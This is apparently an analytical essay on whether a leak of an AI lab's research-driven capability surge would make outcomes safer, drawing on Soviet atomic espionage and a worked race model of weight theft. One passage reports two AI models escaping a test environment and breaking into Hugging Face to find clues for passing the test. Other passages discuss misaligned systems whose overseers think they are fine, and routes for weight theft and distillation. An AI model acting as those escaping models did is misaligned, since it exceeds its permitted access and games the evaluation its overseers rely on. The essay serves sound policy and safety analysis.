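# Whether a leak of one AI lab's capability surge would make outcomes safer or more dangerous

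## What could leak, and why it matters who receives it

A capability surge is a rapid rise in what one AI company's systems can do, driven largely by AI doing the company's research, that no rival has yet matched. A leak occurs when knowledge of the surge, or the technology behind it, gets out of the company without its leaders choosing to release it. Leaks can range from a rumour about a new model to a copy of the model itself. Some people who study AI safety expect leaks to help by bringing in outside checks and spreading power more widely, while others expect them to do harm by speeding up competitors and giving dangerous systems to less careful groups. They disagree partly because they treat very different leaks, to very different recipients, as the same event.

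### How a surge could stay hidden

Building a leading AI model involves many research tasks, such as writing code, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. When a company's newest model can do some of these tasks, the company builds the next model sooner, and that model can do more of them. This can all happen inside the company, where staff may use a newer model that nobody outside has seen while customers keep using an older one. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help, but a surge can begin well before that.

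In September 2026, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the next level down, where AI does large pieces under close direction. No measured area was fully autonomous. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic conceded that the industry has no standard method for such counts and that using AI to grade AI's work carries its own risk.

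The newest evidence on how much AI speeds up the work, as opposed to how much of the work it does, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its report of 5 November 2026, which The Indian Express summarised in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. It gave little weight to polls in which staff guessed that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. It also warned that the benchmark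 index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, either of which would inflate the estimate.

A developer that moves at *r* times its rivals' pace for *t* months gains (*r* − 1) × *t* months on them, measured at the rivals' pace. At 1.9 times for a year, the gain is about eleven months. The low and high ends of METR's range give under four months and two years. This assumes that rivals do not speed up too, which is doubtful because OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

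### Four things that can leak

News of the surge is the easiest thing to leak, since one employee can pass it on in a sentence. It gives nobody a new capability, but a regulator can open an inquiry in response, and a rival can move staff and chips towards a goal it now knows is reachable. News can also invite theft. METR noted in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection, because thieves do not know to look for it.

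Research ideas are the methods behind the surge, including the record of what the company tried and abandoned. A recipient with its own researchers and computing power can use them to skip experiments that the leader had to run, while a recipient without those resources can do very little with them. Anthropic treated ideas as the sensitive part of METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, explained in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that outsiders therefore cannot properly check METR's work. Anthropic chose to release the news, so this was not a leak, but it shows that a company can release news of a surge while withholding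 the ideas behind it.

Behaviour leaks through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. This takes a large supply of outputs, so a model used only inside the company is a poor target until the company opens it to customers or its outputs escape some other way. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes one such route. Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces, the text a model generates on the way to an answer, from one model to another. Traces are richer training material than answers alone, so the flaw could have made distillation cheaper. Distillation is also at issue in the case of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

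The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and leaking them comes closest to leaking everything. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The company cannot then cut off their access, as it can with a customer who misuses its service. METR wrote in the same essay that a company can undo a release by withdrawing the model, but that the danger of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

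Even so, a thief would need many chips as well as the weights to reproduce a surge. Around 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A thief with the same model but few chips could run only a fraction of that number, while one with large data centres could set the model to work on its successor and so gain the faster pace of development too.

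The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by many governments, reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known security failures of 2026 do not change that finding. Conger recounts in *Autonomous Threat* how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to look for clues to passing the test. The flaw that Xint found exposed reasoning, not weights. Still, the lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it looks, because a state that had secretly copied a model would have strong reason to hide it.

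### Who receives it

News is the most useful kind of leak for the public and regulators. They have little use for weights, though outside researchers with access to a model could test it. Outsiders can also contribute criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. The reviewers faulted the size and framing of a staff survey. They also objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration *before* full automation, which is very close to what METR reported from inside the company that November.

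A rival company is best placed to use leaked ideas, because it already has the staff, the chips and a half-finished model. The ideas could save it substantial time. A rival in the same country would find it awkward to run stolen weights openly, because it has customers, investors and courts to worry about.

Courts are less of an obstacle to a rival state. It may have the computing power to use weights at scale, and it has an intelligence service to get them. It can also learn of a surge that the public never hears about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the Chinese government would probably find out about a secret American project whether or not the American public did. If he is right, secrecy is less effective against the adversary it is meant to keep out than against the people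 who might have provided a check on the project.

Criminals have few chips and no laboratory, so research ideas are nearly useless to them, but they could use a finished model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone may download, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model stolen in the middle of a surge would presumably be more capable than GLM-5.3.

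Recipients can also pass on what they get. A rival that posts stolen weights online, or releases a distilled copy as an open-weight model, gives every other potential recipient access too.

### The two views

Those who think a leak could help worry about how few people would otherwise know of the surge. Kokotajlo expects a company that reaches human-level AI to hide it for months. A few dozen people would judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system whose overseers believe it is fine. Even if they were right, the same small group would hold unprecedented power. He estimates that opening the work to outsiders would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety questions. Conger quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face,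 drawing a similar lesson from the July breach: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Another argument is that a company has less reason to rush towards an advance it cannot keep to itself.

Those who think a leak would do harm argue that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to study a worrying result and still be in front when it resumes, but one that is only a month ahead can't. A leak removes that slack by helping rivals catch up, and those rivals may be less careful. McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds, arguing that faster rivals would worsen the risks that METR worries about. Kokotajlo once held a version of this view. He thought openness would set off an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. He changed his mind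 because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway.

Much therefore depends on whether the rivals could work any harder, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident of his answer. It matters just as much whether the leader would use its lead to be more cautious. The little evidence on this is not very encouraging. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work, or about 12% of the portion that AI-driven research used. The company regards these as conservative estimates and computing power as an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs people more than chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in September for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was still at the company measuring the acceleration. None of this settles what the company would do with a long lead and a frightening test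 result, so we can't assume it would pause.

The argument that a leak would make outcomes safer is mostly an argument for disclosure. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and wants terrorists kept away from the weights, but a leak doesn't guarantee that the information will get out without the weights.

### What a leak can change

The effects fall under six headings, and a single leak can push several of them at once.

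- The lead gets shorter. If the lead is *L* months and the leak saves the recipient *s* months, *L* − *s* months remain. News on its own may save almost nothing. Weights can save the whole of *L*, at least as far as the stolen model goes.
- The incentive to race changes, and it can change in either direction. A rival that discovers it is far behind may drop safety work to catch up. A developer that expects its next advance to leak as well has less to win by arriving first.
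- More developers run dangerous systems, and each brings its own chance of an accident. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The numbers are only illustrative. Less careful recipients would make the total worse.
- Outside scrutiny increases, chiefly when the recipients are the public and regulators. A company can also provide it by choice. Anthropic plans to give resident outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.
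- Power becomes less concentrated, though perhaps not by much. If weights pass from one company to one foreign government, two parties hold them and everybody else is where they were before.
- Distrust grows, inside companies as well as between states. Kokotajlo imagines a security team using the new AI to work out which employees might be leaking, and a White House reluctant to consult outside experts because each of them is a leak risk. Fear of leaks can in this way shrink the circle of people able to object.

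### How long the leads are

How much a leak could take away depends on the size of the lab's lead, and public measurements suggest that leads are fairly small. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average lag at around three months. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

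The published differences between the leading companies are smaller still. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March four of them were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. The exact spread was 22 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth's about 53% of the time.

These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the correction may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services, and a poorly configured service can make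 a model look worse than it is.

All these comparisons involve models that people outside the company can already use. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a capability three to nine months after it first exists. Adding this to Epoch's four-month lag would put the best downloadable model seven to thirteen months behind the best model inside a laboratory. But the guess describes ordinary product cycles, and a company in the middle of a surge might stay silent for longer. It might also be more open. METR's November report disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, all of which had finished training since July.

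A company's rivals have unannounced models too, so the delay before it announces a model is not the same as its lead over them. Measuring a secret lead would require comparing what two companies hold internally on the same day, which no public index does. Benchmarks would also be poorly suited to that comparison. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, which are mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. Anthropic likewise acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

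Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up depend on whether they include unreleased models. The company published an estimate of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the released models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.

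## Soviet spying on the atomic bomb

The best-documented leak of a decisive technology is the passing of atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first nuclear weapons. The United States tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. No other country had the bomb until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy of an American design. Historians have since studied decrypted cables and part of the Soviet archives, but they still disagree about how much the spying helped.

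### What the spies passed on

The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain. In 1944 he joined the British delegation at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He helped to develop the version that the Soviets later copied and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, knew as much about it as anyone. Ted Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence. The US Energy Department's history of the project describes his material as thinner than Fuchs's but important as a supplement and confirmation. Alan Nunn May, a British scientist, supplied data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb. Other spies sent plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a piece of the bomb's trigger. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were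 spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that the Soviets received about 10,000 pages in total.

The design mattered most. A bomb needs a critical mass, enough uranium-235 or plutonium to start a chain reaction, and must hold it together long enough for much of the fuel to react. The simpler method is to fire one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. The harder method is implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The amount of fuel needed falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts that amount to a quarter.

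Plutonium doesn't work in the gun design, because some of its atoms split spontaneously and set off the reaction too early. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on and did not know this. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, call the warning about this problem the most valuable thing Fuchs and Hall sent.

The implosion design also helped the Soviet Union get around its shortage of good uranium ore. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply, and in December 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Extracting enough uranium-235 from the poor ore that remained would have been slow and expensive. But poor ore was good enough for breeding plutonium in a reactor, and the implosion design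 made it possible to use that plutonium in a bomb. The leak of the design therefore undermined the Western policy of controlling materials. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if they had got it sooner, their first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon.

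Soviet intelligence received the implosion design from two separate spies, and it needed the second account because a match made an American hoax much less likely. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who took charge of the Soviet project, tended to suspect that good intelligence was a trap. In October 1941, a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Beria thought his British sources were too good to be true. His scientists were also cautious because they believed he might have them shot if the first test failed.

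### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet test came four years after the American one. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. On that estimate, spying saved two to three years and removed a third or more of the lead the United States would otherwise have had. A 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates that it saved about two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Holloway's figure seems to be a well-informed guess rather than a calculation. The date of the first Soviet enriched uranium gives the figure some support, because without the implosion design the Soviet Union would have needed to build a gun bomb, which it could not have done before 1951.

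Michael Gordin, another historian of the period, doubts that the spying saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it. Only Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, saw everything, and they set up separate teams to confirm it. Gordin thinks this work may have taken as much time as the documents saved, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". A contributor to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says instead that Soviet scientists avoided every dead end the Americans had hit and so finished in a fraction of the time.

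The Soviet timetable gives Gordin some support. Kurchatov first aimed to finish in 1947. By then he had long had the design but lacked plutonium, partly because his engineers had to shut their first production reactor for a year. Uranium was scarce too. In 1945 a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting. Spies could not supply uranium, so getting the design years before the fuel could save the Soviets only part of the time the design had taken to invent.

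Still, the spies sent details of plants and reactors as well as the bomb's design, and checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. It seems plausible that their reports saved the Soviets about two years, though the real figure could be much lower or higher.

Washington did not know that spying was shortening its lead. Groves settled on an estimate of twenty years for the Soviets to build a bomb. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date. In September 1949, after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave 1951 as the earliest possible date. A developer that doesn't know about a leak will overestimate its lead, and may plan to use time it no longer has.

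### Ted Hall's case for a second nuclear power

Hall argued that a leak can make the world safer, and he acted on that argument. According to notes from the KGB's archive, he told his Soviet contact in 1944 that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. He didn't want the country to enter a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail". His later explanation was less partisan. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he recalled worrying about what the United States might do with a monopoly if a depression followed the war. Elsewhere he suggested that the Americans might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviets had not had one.

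Some of the other atomic spies also thought the bomb too powerful for one country to hold, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident, defended his early work in his memoirs by arguing that the world is safer with more than one nuclear power. The journalist David Lindorff has recently revived the argument in a book about Hall, introduced in ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024). Lindorff credits Hall and Fuchs with helping to create mutual deterrence.

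Hall said that he had meant only to tell Moscow that the project existed. The KGB's notes make this hard to believe, since they record him saying that the Soviets should "stay abreast of the progress of experiments". Even if he did mean only that, the report he gave his first contact already covered the basic science of the implosion bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

Timing is also a problem for his argument. If Holloway is right, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1952 even if Hall had stayed silent, so spying only made it a nuclear power two or three years earlier. Hall's defenders need to show that the world was better off with a second nuclear power that much sooner, and his critics need to show that it was worse off.

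The evidence on blackmail is mostly against Hall. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped to use the monopoly to pressure Moscow, but Stalin set out to show that he would not be intimidated, and he blockaded Berlin in 1948 without a bomb of his own. Barton Bernstein, one of the reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, points out that President Truman refused to endorse plans for using nuclear weapons in that crisis. The West did not launch a preventive war either. But Hall could not have known this in 1944, and four years of restraint don't prove that two or three more would have followed.

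The Soviet bomb may also have helped start the Korean War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, citing historians of Soviet espionage, reports that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out, but they intervened anyway. On this account, the war might have come later or not at all without the spying.

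This is a serious charge, but it depends on knowing why Stalin acted as he did. Gordin, who has worked through the Soviet documents, calls Stalin's true views on the bomb "a cipher". The communist victory in China also came between the two decisions and gave Stalin another reason to be bolder. Hall's defenders could add that the United States fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons, even though its stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to 830 in 1952. Fear of Soviet retaliation may have contributed to that restraint, so the Soviet bomb could have made the war more likely and also helped to keep it from becoming nuclear.

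*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, suggests that the discovery of Nunn May's spying in 1946 may have reduced the chance that the United States would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. That chance was probably small already. Bernstein notes that the American plan asked the Soviets to accept inspection early and trust the United States to share its secrets later. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

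Fuchs signed a written confession in London in January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The timing alone does not show that the confession caused the order. Gordin warns against a similar inference about the Soviet test. American officials used the test to justify expanding production of bomb fuel, but they had drawn up the plans months earlier.

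Gordin reasonably declines to guess how things would have gone without the leak. Historians can't observe what Stalin and Truman would have done if the Soviet test had come in 1952 instead of 1949, yet Hall's claim about China and his critics' claim about Korea both depend on it. Hall called such talk "purely hypothetical". He also conceded that he had been naive about Stalin's Soviet Union, according to a Kirkus Reviews review of a book about him. That weakens his original reason for choosing the Soviet Union as the recipient, though the case for a balance of power does not require the second power to be a good one.

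### The Smyth Report

The United States also gave some secrets away on purpose. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a book-length official account of the Manhattan Project. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would learn most of what the report contained anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and couldn't discuss.

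Groves allowed the report to be released because he thought only the advanced technical details were dangerous. His critics thought a general outline of what had worked would save a rival a lot of time. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, said the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Gordin largely agrees with the critics. Soviet scientists used the report as a guide to separating isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve.

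One advantage of the Smyth Report over the stolen papers was that anyone could read it. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his intelligence from most of his staff, who attributed his good guesses to scientific intuition. The report, by contrast, could serve as a primer for the thousands of engineers the Soviet government drafted into the project.

The report left out implosion, and American officials continued to protect the subject. Princeton Alumni Weekly relates that when physicists at the University of Pennsylvania wrote a book on the science behind the report, security concerns delayed publication until 1948 and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion. Fuchs and Hall had already given the design to Moscow, so the omission withheld from American readers something the Soviet Union knew. The report's own effect is hard to measure because the Soviets had the outline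 from the report and many of the missing details from spies. Bernstein considers the size of that effect still unclear.

Public news seems to have moved the Soviet leadership more than secret intelligence did. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* traces the start of the Soviet project to the spy reports of 1941. Holloway agrees that the intelligence was important, but he describes a project that stayed small for years. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for just 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

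The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Fuchs passed on American ideas for it in 1948, and in the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead. Beria, busy with the first atomic test, did nothing. After newspapers reported Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, Stalin signed the necessary decrees within a month.

### Hidden from Congress, known in Moscow

Groves worked hard to keep the Manhattan Project secret from Congress, which he feared would cut its enormous budget or investigate its leaders after the war. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies.

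This secrecy kept the project hidden from the Axis powers and most American politicians, but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies learned of it before the FBI knew that it existed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Stalin knew about it before Truman did. The secrecy itself was also a clue. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped discussing nuclear fission, inferred from this that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

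The secrecy continued after the war. Truman's government withheld the size of the nuclear arsenal from Congress, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional atomic energy committee, complained that legislators could not sensibly decide military budgets without it. The atomic program is a fairly close precedent for Kokotajlo's fear that a secret AI project would avoid scrutiny from critics at home while a foreign government spied on it.

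A lack of information also helped drive the Allied project, which got much of its urgency from fear of a German bomb. In 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build one. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. Although Germany in effect decided against a bomb, and its whole nuclear effort probably involved about 1,000 people, the Allies kept racing to build one first.

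A leak from Berlin in 1942 would have removed much of the reason for haste. A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes the general point that a developer that can't see its rivals has to assume they are at least level with it, and so has reason to spend as little as possible on safety. Yet good news from Germany might not have stopped the project. The first test came two months after Germany surrendered, and by then the Americans had other uses in mind for the bomb.

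### What carries over to AI

Restrictions on selling advanced chips are the counterpart to the ore policy. If a leaked research idea let a rival train a strong model on fewer or worse chips, it would weaken those restrictions much as the implosion design weakened the Western hold on uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas would matter a great deal if AI progress depends on a few key insights, and much less if it depends mainly on making models bigger. Some of what a leading laboratory knows, such as which experiments are worth running, may not be written down for a spy to copy.

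Like the Smyth Report, Anthropic's release of METR's findings without the evidence behind them relied on a distinction between safe outlines and dangerous details. An outline can still help a capable rival, and withholding the details protects very little if someone has already leaked them.

Stealing a model's weights differs from stealing the design of a bomb. Fuchs and Hall gave Moscow instructions, and the Soviet Union then needed mines, reactors and four more years to build the bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. The thief can also check it more easily, by trying it out at once, although a trial might not reveal sabotage. The estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years is therefore a poor guide to how much time a theft of weights would save.

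Stolen weights from a capability surge could also help to build their own successor, whereas physicists who have a bomb design must still design the next bomb themselves. After Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb arrived in 1948, the Soviet government gave it to one group of physicists and kept it from another. The first hydrogen bomb design that the Soviets tested, in 1953, came from Sakharov, who was in the group that had not seen the information.

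*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying would probably increase the danger from AI, based partly on a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a narrow lead encourages developers to neglect safety. It also warns that secrecy could make a misaligned system harder to recognise. Hall's argument has no real equivalent to the danger of misalignment. He could assume that a bomb would stay put until its owners decided to use it, so two owners could deter each other. If a stolen model is misaligned, the thief has the same problem as the company it stole from, and the threat of retaliation does not restrain the model.

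## A rival steals the weights during the surge: a worked example

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, so AI has no equivalent of the Soviet timetable to study. People who work on AI safety have instead argued over invented cases, such as the one below, which comes from an online debate. Its simple arithmetic helps show which facts about the two sides would make a theft matter.

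### Two steps from superintelligence

Company X has a model that can do about 90% of the work of AI research. Running at full speed, X needs four months to build a much better model and four more to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Its rival Y, which could be another company or a foreign state, has a fifth of X's computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, Y needs 20 months for each of these steps once it has a model as good as X's. Y needs about 18 months to build such a model itself if it doesn't steal X's.

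On these central estimates, X wins easily whether or not Y steals the weights. X finishes in month 8, while Y finishes in month 40 with the stolen weights and in month 58 without them. Even after a theft, X could stop work for two and a half years and still finish first.

Neither side knows these numbers. X is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months. It knows less about Y, so its range for each of Y's steps is 5 to 80 months. Y, equally unsure about X, thinks X needs 1 to 16 months a step. The estimate of 18 months for Y to match X's current model has a range of 12 to 24. If X is cautious, it will plan for the fast end of the ranges for Y.

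The debate's version of the example assumes that Y could plausibly reach superintelligence as soon as 5 months after a theft, or in 12 + 5 = 17 months without one. But 5 months is the fast end for a single step, and Y has two to complete. If both steps take 5 months, the figures become 10 months with the theft and 12 + 10 = 22 months without it. If the speeds of the two steps are independent, two very fast steps are less likely, and Y's earliest plausible date is later still. The correction gives X more time in both cases, but X still loses 12 months to the theft, the least time it thinks Y would need to catch up unaided.

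Those 12 months limit how much of its computing power X can give to safety work. If X gives a share *f*, its two steps take 8 / (1 − *f*) months. To be sure of finishing by month *W*, it must keep *f* at or below 1 − 8/*W*. X can therefore give at most 20% if Y might arrive in month 10, and about 64% if Y can't arrive before month 22.

Even 20% is a lot by companies' current standards. A developer that spends about 6%, as Anthropic did in one week of July 2026, could continue at that rate after the theft and still be ahead of Y's earliest plausible date. The lost year matters to X only if X would have used it.

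The worst case may also be less likely than X's ranges suggest. Much of X's uncertainty about Y is uncertainty about how hard the next two steps are, and both sides have to take them. If a step is easy enough for Y to finish in 5 months with a fifth of X's chips, X should need about one month. Y would get there first only if it found a shortcut X had missed, or if X had slowed down for safety work without realising how easy the next step was.

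Still, fear might be enough to start a race. After a theft, Y has seen the model and thinks X could be as little as two months from superintelligence. X knows Y has the weights. Each would much rather win than lose, and neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its computing power on safety. So X may rush even though it's probably years ahead.

### When a theft matters most

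The 18-month gap and Y's shortage of chips are both assumptions, and Epoch AI measured a lag of only about four months for open-weight models. The table shows the results under different assumptions. All figures are months after the theft, and in every row X finishes in month 8 if it goes at full speed. The "earliest" columns use the fast end of X's estimates for Y. For a four-month lag, the uncertainty is scaled down in proportion.

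| Y's position | Expected finish with theft | Expected finish without | Earliest finish with theft | Earliest finish without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's compute, 18 months behind | 40 | 58 | 10 | 22 |
| A fifth of X's compute, 4 months behind | 40 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| Equal compute, 18 months behind | 8 | 26 | 2 | 14 |
| Equal compute, 4 months behind | 8 | 12 | 2 | 5 |

A theft does the most damage when the rival has plenty of chips and a poor model. With equal computing power and an 18-month lag, stealing the weights turns a comfortable win for X into an expected tie. A rival that has few chips and is only four months behind gains little, because it would soon have had a similar model anyway and has too few chips to improve either one quickly. Restrictions on chip sales therefore reduce the damage from a theft.

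How good the insurance is depends on whether a fifth of the chips means a fifth of the speed. Y could move faster than that if having fewer chips leads its researchers to choose their experiments more carefully. If speed rose only with the square root of computing power, Y would need about 18 months for the two steps instead of 40, and a theft would threaten X much more.

The table also leaves out every competitor except Y. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the leading American company is only about a month ahead of its nearest competitors, and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind until China steals an American model. The American leader could therefore pause for only about a month even if China stole nothing. The theft would matter more if all the American companies had agreed to pause,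 because China would then be the nearest rival still working.

Y could also steal more than once. If it can copy each new model soon after X finishes it, X can never build a lead, however fast it works, though X may also have less reason to hurry.

### Whether seeing a rival's model would calm a race

Some participants in the debate thought theft could make a race less intense, because the thief learns how good the stolen model is. They compared this with counting nuclear weapons. Two rivals might be level while each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each works faster as a precaution, notices the other doing the same, and becomes more worried. An inspection would have shown both that they were level. On this view, the safest arrangement might be for the major powers to have access to each other's models, and it isn't obvious that protecting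 weights from theft makes a race less dangerous.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a thief who copies a model can use it for AI research the same day, while an inspector who counts warheads doesn't acquire any. A country with several thousand warheads also gains little from more, whatever its enemy has, so it can safely stop building them. But if Y thinks X is using the original model to make something better, Y can't safely leave its stolen copy idle.

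Inspecting the stolen model also calms a rival only if the rival had feared something worse. Inspection might have calmed the Allies in 1942, when they overestimated the German bomb project. But a government that had underestimated the other side's AI would be alarmed by what it found. There is some reason to think companies and governments underestimate each other's AI now, since many don't expect superintelligence soon from their own work, let alone a rival's. They could easily start to overestimate it later, so it's hard to know in advance whether inspection would reassure them.

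X could instead let Y send questions to the model without handing over the weights. Y would learn what the model could do but could not retrain it or run thousands of copies on AI research. X would have trouble proving that Y was talking to its best model and not to an older or deliberately weakened one. Some groups are building tools for this kind of outside access, but X may find it hard to convince Y without revealing secrets about the model. X would also have to limit the number of questions, or Y could train its own model on the answers.

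If X and Y could solve those problems, limited access would give both sides most of the reassurance and reduce X's lead much less than theft would. People who want rivals to see each other's models would therefore have reason to prefer it to theft. But building such a system takes time and cooperation, and Y can attempt a theft without either. Spies might also provide some of the reassurance by reporting on the model without copying it.

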